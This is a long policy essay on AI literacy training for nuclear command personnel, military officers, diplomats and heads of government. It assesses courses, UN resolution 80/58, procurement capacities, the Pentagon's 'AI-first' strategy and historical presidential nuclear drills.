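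If the whole grant was spent on the first group, it came to about $15,400 per participant. That may be a low price for training someone who briefs generals on nuclear options, but few ministries could afford to train a whole department this way. The Institute for Security and Technology is already recruiting again. Its *Call for Applications* for 2027 gives a deadline of 8 January and keeps the aim of building a global network.

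### One day with imagined futures

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) had already brought the two fields together in April 2025, at a one-day workshop in Washington on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). According to IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), the sixty participants included the Pentagon official in charge of buying NC3 systems, a former commander of US Strategic Command, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir.

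The organisers asked how AI in NC3 might change nuclear deterrence over the next five years. They described four imagined worlds, called AI Stability Zone, AI Arms Race, Human Controlled Stability and Asymmetric Instability. The worlds differed in how much AI was in NC3, what rules governed it and how closely people supervised it. For each world, groups discussed how AI would affect attack warning, decision support and adaptive targeting, which means changing targets as a situation develops.

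Fictional scenarios let people with and without security clearances discuss the same problem, since nobody had to reveal how a real system works. But a scenario only reflects how its writer thinks AI will behave. Participants could discuss the failure of a warning system without ever watching a program fail. A year later, the accelerator promised the experience of watching one fail.

The two events also had different purposes. The workshop helped IST and its guests identify problems, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, named two that had emerged from IST's work. Government purchasing could not keep up with new technology, and NC3 operators were reluctant to add powerful AI tools because they distrusted the tools and doubted the quality of the data. Reiner still expected AI to "seep into" many parts of NC3, such as warning, merging intelligence, routing messages and drafting options.

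Some of the operators' reluctance may come from a lack of education or from algorithm aversion, but an operator who doubts software because its data are poor could be right. A course that only made such operators more willing to use AI could remove a useful check.

Senior people will come to a one-day workshop. The official responsible for buying NC3 systems can probably spare a day but not ten months of seminars, so the accelerator is unlikely to replace these workshops.

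### What the General Assembly asked for

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, on military AI and its implications for international peace and security. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, summarises the parts relevant to training. The resolution recognises that states need to narrow the gaps in digital technology and AI, both within countries and between developed and developing ones. It asks for particular attention to the needs of developing countries, and links these aims to international cooperation and capacity-building.

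The resolution also reaffirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. It defines that cycle broadly, from pre-design work through testing, sale, purchase and use to retirement. This definition widens the group of people who need courses. If a government's duties begin before it signs a contract, its purchasing officers need to understand AI, not only its diplomats and commanders.

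General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so resolution 80/58 does not oblige any government to pay for a course or send anyone to it. Organisers can cite it to justify their budgets, and small states can cite it when asking richer ones for help.

### Argüello's nine capacities

Argüello thinks most states will never build advanced military AI and will instead buy or license it, usually from foreign companies. The supplier may still be able to update the software, access it remotely or disable part of it. Foreign sanctions or a government order could interrupt the service. A state that can't check for any of this may not realise that the weapon system it bought has made it dependent on others. If the system then behaves unexpectedly during a crisis, the state may not know whether the cause was an accident, a fault or a deliberate act, and its neighbours will know even less.

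She thinks lectures and workshops will not solve this by themselves and are useful only when they enable a state to do something it could not do before. She lists nine such abilities, which she calls capacities. The nuclear examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from her brief.

| Capacity | What the state is able to do | A nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Use shared and clear terms for the risks | Say which software a promise of human control covers |
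| Legal and policy | Apply international law and its own rules to a system | Review software that ranks targets before anyone uses it |
| Assessment | Evaluate a system, its supplier and its data | Find out which kinds of attack a warning filter learned from |
| Procurement | Investigate before it buys | Ask who can change a radar's software after delivery |
| Supervisory | Audit and monitor a system for as long as it is in use | Notice that false alarms have risen since an update |
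| Red-line analysis | Identify unacceptable outcomes and their early signs | Rehearse a crisis to decide which uses of AI to rule out |
| Incident response | Report, investigate and deal with failures | Tell a rival quickly that an alert was a malfunction |
| Accountability | Assign responsibility among institutions, operators and suppliers | Name who answers for a wrong summary that reached a leader |
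| Decommissioning | Suspend, change or retire a system safely | Go back to the older warning process without a gap |

Argüello takes many of her methods from the nuclear field. Nuclear operators keep records of what material they have, where it is and who controls it, and she wants states to do the same for the AI models and data in their armed forces. Nuclear plants invite foreign experts to review their safety without giving away secrets, and she suggests similar visits to compare how states buy and test AI. She also wants states to agree in advance on contacts and procedures for reporting AI failures, because these would be hard to set up during a crisis.

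Her brief is about military AI in general. Buying from abroad is also less of a concern for the larger nuclear-armed states, which make most of their nuclear systems at home. But a domestic supplier can know more than its customer too, as GAO's audits of American purchases suggest. States without nuclear weapons matter as well, since some are allies whose radars or intelligence reports could influence how a nuclear power sees a crisis.

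Several of the nine capacities depend on the basic lessons of generic training about how AI works and fails. An auditor can't judge whether a warning filter's false-alarm rate is acceptable without understanding base rates, and a lawyer who thinks all AI works like rule-based software will write a poor contract. Argüello also wants operators and commanders to learn when not to rely on an output and how to avoid automation bias. But she argues that a government should do more than train people. Even a well-trained official can't audit a system without the right to see the supplier's test records.

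In her brief, Argüello cites no state that acquired these capacities and then had fewer accidents. She bases her confidence that armed forces can learn a culture of risk reduction on a comparison with nuclear security. Nuclear operators can weigh and count their material, whereas software is easy to copy and may change overnight. She accepts that the two technologies differ profoundly and says states should not copy nuclear practice mechanically.

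Auditing is also limited because records often can't show why a model gave a particular answer, even when they show what it produced, which version produced it and who acted on it. Better contracts won't remove this limit. Argüello allows for it by holding institutions responsible for a system even when the technical cause of a failure remains unclear.

### Counting attendance

The organisers report attendance of 47 in Geneva, 60 at the Washington workshop and 26 in the accelerator, but publish much less about what participants learned. UNIDIR's account of the orientation course includes no test results. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report*, feedback on an exercise held that year consists of testimonials, which show that some participants were satisfied but are weak evidence of learning.

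The organisers might fairly answer that a multiple-choice quiz would not measure what they aim for. IST says it values practical fluency over research papers, and UNIDIR wants diplomats to know and trust one another. Argüello, who supports capacity-building, applies a stricter standard. She writes that states should judge cooperation by the practical capacities it builds, and she warns against mistaking frequent meetings for lower risk.

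Her list suggests tests based on the work officials do. Before and after a course, teachers could give diplomats a draft commitment on human control and ask which kinds of software it does not cover. They could ask purchasing officials which clauses are missing from a sample contract.

The accelerator has far more applicants than places, so IST could run a randomised trial by drawing lots among equally suitable candidates. But IST chooses people partly for how close they are to decisions, and it may not want to decide a missile-crew evaluator's place by lot.

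### Places for the United States and its allies

IST told applicants in February that it would prefer candidates from the United States and its allies and partners. Twenty of the 26 people it chose work for the US government or for laboratories, plants and institutes that the government funds. None of the 26 works for the government of any other nuclear-armed state.

This is a serious gap for a programme meant to reduce the risk of nuclear war. A false alarm in Russia or Pakistan could be as dangerous as one in the United States, and teaching Americans to question a warning system does not stop an officer elsewhere from trusting a similar one completely. If only one side takes such courses, its diplomats may also come to talks with concepts that the other side did not help develop.

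IST replies that this was the first group and that it hopes to recruit a larger and more varied one next time. There is also a practical argument for starting at home. Many participants work on American nuclear forces and might speak less freely with a Chinese or Russian official in the room, and their employers might not let them attend. The group did include people from NATO and the UN, who work with many governments.

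A mixed course may be easier to hold under the UN than at an American institute. UNIDIR's new centre, whose early hosts include Pakistan, is a possible venue. The course's teachers could use an invented country and sensor data, much as IST used imagined worlds. Formal talks among nuclear-armed states are a separate and harder problem.

### Funders and AI companies as teachers

Philanthropic money from the Carnegie Corporation supported IST's accelerator, and Longview Philanthropy, which gives grants for work on catastrophic risks, supported the 2025 workshop. A Longview staff member belongs to the accelerator's first group. The speakers at a dinner before the workshop included a growth executive from Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon. Microsoft presented one of IST's awards events.

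None of this proves that anyone changed a lesson to suit a sponsor. Sponsors can still influence what a course leaves out, even if their contracts set no terms on its content. A company has reasons to demonstrate its best product and discuss risks that its next product will fix, but fewer reasons to discuss whether a government should buy the product at all. A foundation concerned with catastrophe may focus too much on extreme scenarios, though officials more often have to deal with a slightly wrong summary.

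Some courses outside nuclear policy also include speakers from the AI industry. The August 2026 programme for a congressional course on AI, published by Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026), lists Jensen Huang among the speakers at the main dinner. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI models.

Shah argues that the industry should be involved because nuclear specialists who don't meet the people building AI will keep debating systems they have only imagined. This is a strong argument, since governments build little of the newest technology themselves. It supports inviting engineers, but they don't have to choose the examples. IST also promised to show participants how researchers evaluate AI systems, the part of the week most likely to reveal failures.

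Organisers could reduce the risk quite cheaply by having someone with nothing to sell repeat the demonstration with awkward inputs, and by letting participants choose some of the questions. Participants who have seen a model fail in front of its developer are better prepared for the next sales visit. Organisers could also publish the timetable and say who paid for each part.

### Missions with nobody to spare

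The countries that most need help with AI are often the least able to spare someone to learn about it. UNIDIR acknowledges that delegates from smaller missions, including those from the Global South, have to follow disarmament along with several other subjects being discussed in Geneva at the same time. If a mission with two diplomats sends one on a two-week course, it loses half its diplomatic staff for that time and may miss the meetings that the course is meant to prepare them for.

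Funding solves only part of this problem. The accelerator covers the whole cost of the week in California and lets participants keep their jobs, but it expects them to commit fully to the main parts of a ten-month programme. Unlike a large ministry, a small one may have no one to cover for an absent colleague, and its only disarmament officer may not have the seven years' experience that IST looks for.

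Argüello's answer is to share the finished work. She proposes a basic package open to all states, with model contract clauses, checklists for assessing suppliers, forms for reporting incidents and a short list of questions to ask before AI goes into a sensitive military function. She has drafted one such list herself. Before signing a contract, a government should know:

- who controls updates and remote access;
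- which foreign laws bind the supplier;
- whether its own experts can test and audit the system;
- what happens after an incident;
- whether it could leave the supplier without losing an ability it needs.

An official can use a list like this immediately, without having taken a course, but it won't help them judge the supplier's answers. A small mission needs someone to call for that, and UNIDIR's centre could help if it has experts who reply within days. Several small states could also share one trained adviser if they are willing to let the same person see what each of them is buying.

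## AI education for military officers

By November 2023, 32 governments had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a list of ten measures that the United States developed and first presented in The Hague that February. Under Provision G, states should train the people who use military AI, and those who approve its use, to understand a system's "capabilities and limitations" well enough to judge when to use it, and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

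Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the declaration, wrote a commentary on it with the military lawyer Chris Jenks, under the same title. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that provision G is about operators and commanders. Their definition of military AI includes software that merges intelligence or advises leaders, as well as weapons. The declaration doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but on this reading it covers both a warning officer who sees missile tracks that AI has filtered and the general who approved the filter.

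The declaration is not legally binding, and provision G sets no minimum length for the training and requires neither a test nor a refresher. A government could show its officers a short video and report that they now "sufficiently understand" the system. Steene and Jenks expect understanding the system to reduce automation bias, but in the trial in Pakistan, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors.

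### From every Marine to a few majors

The American course with the widest reach is also the shortest, at about 45 minutes. The U.S. Marine Corps order *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (May 2026) requires every active-duty and reserve Marine to complete it online by 31 December. Marines take it once, and those who join later have a year after their entry-level training to finish it.

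The Marine Corps' mandatory AI course introduces basic concepts and military uses of AI. Students try out a language model, and experts answer questions on camera. A spokesman told Marine Corps Times that the course covers "responsible use considerations" (*Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end*, 2026), but the news site Task & Purpose could not immediately find out what the experts say about policy. According to the order, Marines should finish with "an intrinsic motivation" to keep experimenting with AI tools so that they can work faster. The order calls this experimentation "risk-informed" but does not list the ways AI fails as a course subject.

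Even a 45-minute course can include a good example of AI failure. Task & Purpose describes an experiment in which Marines fooled an AI security camera with methods that included turning somersaults and hiding under a cardboard box. A Marine who hears that story will probably remember that software can miss what it has not seen before. The Corps enters each completed course in the Marine's training record, so a commander can check who has finished it, but the record does not show whether those Marines could spot a wrong answer.

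An elective at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in Kansas is 64 times as long. The college teaches officers who are moving up to major and will soon run staffs. In *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026), the instructors say the course has two halves. Students first learn how engineers build and train language models, how the models take in data, and what tokens are (the small pieces a model breaks text into). Each student then builds an AI agent for a problem in their next unit. A Zambian officer built one that helps soldiers understand military doctrine, and an American major built one that analyses the data small detachments collect.

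Nearly two thirds of the students had little or no experience using AI on operations, and the instructors say everyone met the learning objectives. They call the graduates "ambassadors" who will spread the skill to other units. Some of the early lessons will move into the college's compulsory curriculum.

On the first day, the instructors ask how many people know how their rifle works. The comparison with AI is useful because soldiers also learn what to do when a rifle malfunctions. Unlike a jammed rifle, however, a malfunctioning language model keeps producing output. Firearms instructors sometimes put a dummy round in a magazine so that the student faces an unexpected stoppage. An AI instructor could similarly hide a wrong date in a summary and see who finds it, though Hauck doesn't describe such a drill.

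The School of Advanced Military Studies, part of the same college, tried a much shorter module in July 2025. Six students from the previous class wrote it with help from two teachers. *Lethality, innovation, and transformation* (Yandura, 2025) reports that the module covered the theory and ethics of AI, practice with several tools, and how to lead units that use them.

Some students arrived sceptical. One armour officer said his thinking had changed by the end of the first day. Maj. Callum Knight, a British intelligence officer, had thought of AI as "just a data point" and left calling it "an imperative". Yandura teaches at the school, and an article of this kind is unlikely to quote students who remained unimpressed. Still, the quick move from doubt to enthusiasm deserves some attention, because Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI followed its advice more often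 than people with none.

### Courses for senior leaders

*Michigan National Guard Trains Senior Leaders to Harness Artificial Intelligence* (Breen, 2026) describes a January 2026 course on AI for the Guard's senior officers and enlisted leaders. Lt. Col. Jack Long of the Office of Naval Research told them it was "time to get comfortable with it". He compared AI to a calculator, which makes an engineer faster without replacing them. The speakers also warned that poor data and vague prompts lead to poor results, and explained how a system with a human in the loop differs from a fully automated one.

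Comparing a language model to a calculator is misleading because a calculator gives everyone the same correct answer, while a language model may answer the same question differently a minute later. The warning about vague prompts is true, but blaming vague prompts implies that the user is at fault, so a commander might conclude that a careful question guarantees a reliable answer. Experts wrote the questions in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark, and the models still often gave contradictory answers.

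A month later, teachers from the Army War College, which educates senior officers, gave a course called AI 201 to the Pennsylvania National Guard. In *AI education enhances workforce productivity* (Smith, 2026), assistant professor Kelly Ihme says, "No one's really teaching this type of material yet". Her students break a task into parts and ask which parts AI can handle, which parts people should do without it, and whether to use AI for the task at all. She also urges them to use AI regularly.

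One participant, Sgt. Maj. Michael Donalski, concluded that people need to know how to do a task themselves before AI can help them with it. This rule would be demanding for a warning centre, which would have to keep teaching new officers to read the separate sensors. An officer who has only seen merged sensor data can't easily tell when the software has merged it badly.

A course on AI for generals and admirals began in June 2022. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Partners Develop Executive Course on AI ML Foundations for Senior Leaders* describes the first session, which the school developed with Stanford University and the Defense Innovation Unit for about two dozen senior leaders. Subjects included neural networks (the layered programs behind most modern AI), ethics, programme management and secret projects. Ann Rondeau, the school's president, told participants that they did not all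 need to master the technology but had to be able to "ask those hard questions".

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) scheduled more sessions for 2023, with separate versions for generals and for colonels. The CDAO's *FY 2023 Training Catalog* (2023) gives six learning objectives. Participants would learn to:

- tell several types of AI apart;
- judge how the work of obtaining and cleaning data affects a project;
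- prepare their staff for AI;
- weigh the benefits and limitations of AI in a proposed use;
- fund, build and operate an AI system;
- apply the Pentagon's ethical principles.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology taught several of the sessions for generals under another name, AI for National Security Leaders. MIT's *Educating National Security Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* covers failure in more depth. Instructors spent the first day and a half on the basics and the pitfalls, including how an enemy could manipulate a machine-learning system, and the rest of the course on how to use AI. Roberto Fernandez, one of the course's directors, wanted to produce "smart consumers at the command level".

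That is a good description of what a nuclear commander needs to be, at least when a supplier demonstrates a warning filter. But these accounts are from 2022 and 2023, when officers had barely started to use language models, so a general who took the course then would need another one now.

| Course | Length | Students | Teaching about failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps basic course | 45 minutes | All Marines | "Responsible use", without details | Marine Corps Times |
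| Staff college elective | 48 hours | 130 officers | How the models work, but no drill for errors | Hauck |
| School of Advanced Military Studies | 10.5 hours over three days | Mid-career officers | Ethics of AI | Yandura |
| Michigan National Guard | Three days | More than 40 senior leaders | Poor data, vague prompts | Breen |
| War College staff's AI 201 | Two days | Pennsylvania Guard soldiers and civilians | When to leave AI out of a task | Smith |
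| Course for generals and admirals | Two or three days, plus 3–8 hours of reading | Generals, admirals and senior civilians | One objective in six pairs limitations with benefits; MIT added pitfalls and deception | CDAO; MIT |

*The last column covers what the organisers and reporters describe. Instructors may have taught more.*

Specialists can study AI in much more depth, for example in the Naval Postgraduate School's master's programme in AI, which covers trustworthy AI and protecting machine learning from attack. The school's course for Navy managers and commanders, *Leading in the Cognitive Age*, has military uses, ethics and future trends among its objectives, but no separate objective on how AI fails. The officers who learn most about AI failure may therefore be engineers and analysts, while those who approve its use have had a few days of instruction at most.

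### The "AI-first" order

Much of this teaching supports a policy of rapid AI adoption. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders and commanders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name. He ordered them to build an "AI-first" force and wrote that "speed wins". He considers the risks of moving too slowly greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the danger that an AI system will not behave as its users intend.

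Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. Officials will review the funding of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. A new board meets every month to waive internal rules that slow adoption. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes testing and certification. The strategy also gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models at all levels of secrecy through the GenAI.mil platform. GovCIO Media reports nearly two million users on the page of its article *Stratcom Commander*.

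Hegseth asks each part of the department for a plan to hire and develop people with AI skills, but he does not mention teaching users when to doubt a model. A strategy memo would not necessarily cover what courses should teach, and the instructors in Pennsylvania taught some restraint even though, as Smith reports, the new policy was driving such courses. Rapid adoption is compatible with provision G in principle, because a command could introduce a model quickly and train its officers well.

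In practice, the two compete for time. If a command meets the 30-day target, its instructors have at most a month to learn how a new model fails before their students start using it. A Marine who takes the basic course just once in December 2026 might be using a different model by February.

The department's choice of measurements may matter even more. Hegseth tells officials to track how quickly units adopt AI, how much they use it and how it affects their missions, and to base future funding mainly on use and effect. An officer who decides that a language model should not summarise a warning log does not increase measured use. That decision could count as a positive effect on the mission if it prevented a mistake, but avoided mistakes are hard to count.

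Annett and Giordano argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that this kind of adoption also changes where authority to make decisions lies. If they are right, training only the people who use the tools isn't enough. A commander who never opens GenAI.mil may still choose among three options because a staff officer's AI agent left out a fourth.

### Whether practice teaches doubt

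Supporters of hands-on courses say that officers can learn to use AI and to doubt it at the same time. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes a one-day war game in November 2025 in which 32 students at the college used an AI agent. After two hours of instruction on writing prompts and overriding the AI's output, the students entered their plans, and the agent described how the enemy would react. The groups completed nine turns, compared with about two in a normal day of gaming with dice.

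Capt. Regina Ebell, who helped build the agent, had used AI only casually before. She learned not to accept its first answer, and called AI a partner to guide, "not a magic box that you turn loose and trust blindly". Her colleague Capt. Tyree Meadows said that leaders who had not practised with AI at school would take up important posts unprepared to get the most from it or to recognise when not to use it. Spending a day correcting an agent shows officers what AI mistakes look like, which they may not learn from a lecture.

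Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at Marine Corps University, complains in *Building a New Brain* (2025) that few of the people who pose as AI experts understand the technology well enough to apply it in war. As a result, he writes, students either expect too much of it or stop listening. He wants military colleges to become "battle labs" in which officers solve real problems and their solutions and corrections train the armed forces' own AI models. His longer essay, *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education* (CSIS), suggests that officers could earn credit for finding unusual cases that the machines missed. This would give ambitious officers a reason to look for failures.

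The main weakness of such practice is that students often can't find out whether the AI was right. Nobody knew how a real enemy would have responded to the plans in the war game, so the students could correct a breach of doctrine or a muddled order but had no way to recognise a plausible but wrong forecast. The agent also produced about a page and a half per turn, or more than 13 pages over the day, which is a lot to check while planning a campaign. Hauck reports that the agent exposed blind spots in the students' plans, but doesn't compare these plans with those of groups that played without it.

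Practice can also build confidence faster than judgement. In the nine-country survey, people's willingness to follow AI's advice rose more with their familiarity with AI than with their scores on a quiz about it. Most officers will become familiar with AI by using it for reports, slides and summaries, where errors do little harm and trusting it may well be reasonable. They will learn almost nothing from this about how a program will handle an unfamiliar missile track.

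Another problem with Jensen's plan is that a model that learns from the best classroom solutions will also learn the college's assumptions. An officer who later checks its advice may find it convincing because it repeats what the officer's own teachers said, and so miss errors that both share. Jensen wants experts to review the models and people to attack them on purpose, which could catch some of these errors, but the reviewers would need to come from outside the schools.

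Hands-on work is most likely to teach officers to doubt AI output when the instructor knows the right answer and the student eventually learns it. Instructors can set this up by removing evidence, inventing sources or altering numbers. The staff college expects nearly three times as many officers to leave with AI skills next year. It could plant such errors in some groups' war games and test whether graduates of the elective catch more of them than other students. None of the course descriptions mentions such a test.

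### Missile crews and warning crews

Missile crews are already constantly trained and tested, though on equipment with little modern AI. Gen. Stephen Davis leads Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates America's land-based missiles and bombers. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026), he told senators that the Minuteman III missile had been on alert for 55 years.

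New missile officers used to move quickly between jobs. Some stood alerts, taught others and then evaluated them, often within a four-year first tour. Around 2014, the command introduced a slower path called "three-plus-three". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an officer first learns on the job as a deputy, then becomes a crew commander in charge of about ten missiles. This path is more stable than a diplomat's career, so a lesson about AI that an officer learned as a deputy could still be useful years later.

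The command was also dealing with allegations of widespread cheating on tests among missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Investigators found that "the separation between training and evaluation" had disappeared. The command's leader, Lt. Gen. Stephen Wilson, kept standards high but stopped demanding constant perfection. He put more emphasis on training and on evaluating crews in the field, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

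AI training for these crews should take account of the exam cheating at Malmstrom Air Force Base. People learn when to rely on software partly by trusting it wrongly in a simulator and finding out afterwards. If every such mistake went on an officer's record, officers would be safest giving whatever answer the examiners seemed to want. An exam with one correct answer for each step suits launch procedures, but not decisions about an alert that has a 70 per cent chance of being real.

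Weather forecasters have a scoring method that would fit better. The officer states a probability p that an alert is real, and the examiner later reveals whether it was. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the alert was real and p² if it was false. If alerts of this kind are real with a frequency of q, the average penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

An officer's average penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the true frequency. If 70 per cent of alerts in an exercise are real, an officer who always says 70 per cent has an average penalty of 0.21. One who trusts every alert completely gets 0.30, and one who dismisses them all gets 0.70. The method penalises blind trust and blind doubt without treating a single unlucky answer as a failure. Its drawback for nuclear warning is that an exercise has to include far more attacks than real life does. Instructors would need to explain this to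 officers, who might otherwise expect attacks to be as common at their posts as in the exercise.

The Air Force has training simulators that it could use for AI education. In August 2026, Global Strike Command was promoting one called MindGym (Thurman, 2026, *Global Strike Reimagines Readiness With Tactical Training Simulator*). *King Crow Studios delivers new training defense tech for Striker Airmen* (Green) describes software that lets command-post and communications staff practise NC3 work in a partly virtual setting, because weather and the demands of real missions had made ordinary training difficult. An instructor could add a faulty AI summary to an exercise in either simulator. No AI literacy course specifically for missile crews appears to be public.

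Launch crews may not need much AI education yet. They compare a message with sealed codes, and knowledge of machine learning doesn't help with that. The case for teaching warning crews is stronger, because AI already merges and sorts some of the data that reach people in their position. Hegseth also wants the military workforce, including both groups, to use GenAI.mil. An officer who has let a language model draft routine reports for months without a serious error might then trust AI just as readily on duty.

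US Strategic Command's public statements are mostly about the tools it wants. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in 2024 that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions (*AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). His successor, Adm. Richard Correll, told an intelligence conference in 2026 that he wanted timely intelligence, better merging of data from space sensors, decision-support tools, and war games that can model missions quickly, according to GovCIO Media. He also wanted AI to be integrated in a way that "preserves human judgment". GovCIO's report mentions no training for the people who would use these tools.

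Correll's examples show why officers would need AI education. He said AI can flag signs of change long before an analyst would notice them. The analyst may then have nothing else to check the flag against, and must decide whether to pass on a warning based only on the software. Correll also asked for technology that "a commander refuses to deploy without". A commander who depends on a tool that much may no longer have a staff who can do the work when it fails. Regular exercises with the AI switched off would show whether the staff could still do it.

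Correll warned that other states are investing in deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns to limit political leaders' choices. Warning officers would need training to recognise such material even if Strategic Command had never bought an AI system.

### Officers from other countries

American courses also reach some foreign officers. MIT's programme for senior leaders included some from NATO countries, and officers from several nations took part in the staff college's elective and war game. Lt. Col. Victor Simukonda, the Zambian student, told Hauck that the elective helps officers from different countries think about AI in similar ways, which makes it easier for them to work together. In a crisis, it could help if an American and a British officer meant the same thing by a confidence score. Shared training could also spread an American mistake, because allied staffs who learned on the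 same tools would be less likely to question them.

The few places for foreign officers on American courses do not show what officers learn at home in Britain or France, and they are even less useful for judging how Chinese or Russian warning crews are trained. Knight's enthusiasm in Kansas is one British major's reaction to three days of teaching, and Yandura's article does not connect him with nuclear work.

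Governments that endorsed the political declaration promised to publish appropriate information about how they carry it out. To make officers' AI courses easier to compare, they could release the syllabus, the number of hours spent on AI failures, and the average results of a test with planted errors, without revealing secrets such as how a warning system works.

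## Preparing heads of government and legislators

An American president gains the authority to order a nuclear launch at noon on inauguration day without taking any test, although missile officers spend years in simulators and are tested regularly. Presidents learn most of what they know about their part in a nuclear war from staff briefings, which they can postpone, and occasionally from a drill.

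### What Carter and Reagan practised

On 6 October 1977, Jimmy Carter joined a simulated missile attack conference by telephone and heard that Soviet missiles were on their way. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, he was the first president to take part in such a simulation. He had studied physics and knew nuclear submarines first-hand, so he was better prepared than most. A general told a White House aide that Richard Nixon had avoided the war plans and that Gerald Ford was "hardly enthusiastic" about them.

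When President Carter took part in a nuclear drill, more than 20 people were on the line, and he didn't know most of them. One of his advisers remembered him asking how he could take advice from people when he did not know who they were. Carter also found the handbook of attack options too complicated and wanted a short checklist. The people who wrote it had spent years guessing what a president would need to see, because no president had ever told them. After the drill they simplified the handbook, and the White House limited who could join the call.

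Carter's questions also changed later exercises. In January 1978 he asked how vulnerable the warning satellites were, and planners wrote a scenario in which saboteurs cut the links between the satellites and the ground. His orders in the October drill are still secret, and commanders had instructions to destroy any tapes.

Ronald Reagan had been in office for 13 months before he received a full briefing on the war plans, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. His national security adviser had asked the Pentagon for a one-hour briefing. Reagan had already received several shorter briefings, including a run-through of a simulated missile attack conference. John F. Kennedy waited almost eight months for his war-plan briefing, while Richard Nixon received his within days of taking office.

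A large exercise called Ivy League followed in March 1982. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president, while Reagan watched part of the exercise and telephoned the players on the last day. There is good reason to use a stand-in, because an enemy would want to know how the real president behaves in a drill, but the president then misses the practice.

More seriously, the outline for Reagan's briefing also listed options that did not exist. One was supposed to spare certain cities, but the planners had defined "city" in a way that meant the attack would have destroyed them anyway. Another would have let the president decide whether to launch under attack, but the military considered that decision its own and had made the launch virtually automatic. A president who listened carefully and asked sensible questions could still have come away misinformed.

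Potential successors may be even less prepared. During the same exercises, officials took the health secretary, Richard Schweiker, to a secret location as a possible replacement president. He had served on the armed services committees of both houses of Congress, yet a CIA official noted that Schweiker had trouble understanding the war-plan briefing.

These records are more than forty years old. The National Security Archive leaves open whether any president after Carter took part in a drill like his, and later presidents may have practised in secret.

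Less is public about how leaders elsewhere prepare. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) explains that the chairman of China's Central Military Commission alone has operational authority over nuclear weapons, but this does not show how he is briefed. The Kremlin publishes footage of Vladimir Putin overseeing nuclear exercises, and North Korean state media reported in 2024 that Kim Jong Un had guided a drill of his nuclear command system. Both governments want to impress their rivals, so they have little reason to show their leader dealing with a false alarm. New British prime ministers must at least think about nuclear decisions early, because they write their letters to submarine captains soon after taking office.

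### Ten minutes on AI

If a president today spent one hour on the war plans, as Reagan did, the briefing might cover AI for ten minutes. That is too short to explain machine learning, but long enough to work through one example in which an accurate system raises an alarm that is still probably false. The briefer could then show the president the page or screen used in a missile attack conference and point out which parts software had selected or written.

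The rest of the time would be best spent on decisions that the president can make in advance. One is whether a summary written by a language model may reach the conference. Another is who tells the president, and in what words, if the software and the warning officers disagree. Carter's complaints about the handbook led the staff to rewrite it. A president who asked for AI-written text to be labeled could prompt a similar change, and the labels would already be in place in an emergency that left no time to think about them.

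A half-hour drill would teach a president more than ten minutes would. The staff could plant an error in the summary and tell the president about it afterwards. Potential successors should do the same drill, since they get fewer briefings.

The false options of 1982 show the risk of relying only on briefers from the command that runs a system. These briefers may describe, in good faith, how the system is supposed to work rather than how it actually works. Someone from outside that command, with access to the system's test results, should check the part of the briefing about AI before the president hears it.

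### Would a leader ever hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers argues forcefully that none of this matters much because no leader would let an AI decide. Politicians are usually confident in their own judgement, and they would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. A democratic leader who proposed it would face a public outcry, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. On this view, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping easily agreed on human control in 2024 because neither had ever considered an alternative.

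The commentary adds that armed forces want AI for fast conventional wars with thousands of moving targets, whereas nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals issued by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. However, the requests were public, and a government would be unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects.

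This is a strong case against the idea of an AI that launches missiles by itself, but it is weaker on AI that gives advice. The author also doubts that leaders would blindly follow an AI against their own judgement, but a president woken at night hasn't yet formed a judgement and will base it on what staff say. In 1982 Reagan kept his full legal authority, while the planners decided what his options really were. Software that ranks options or shortens reports could have similar influence, probably without anyone intending it.

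There is demand for such software. After Ivy League, a senior CIA official complained that the stand-in president had been "inundated with information" because nobody filtered the intelligence reports. A language model would be an obvious filter today. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that AI could also recommend options, for instance by flagging a target that matters less to the president's aim or that something else has already destroyed. In the Arms Control Association speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs the Washington campaign and research group, reports that some advocates of AI want it to help commanders "up to and including the president" select options. He also quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission.

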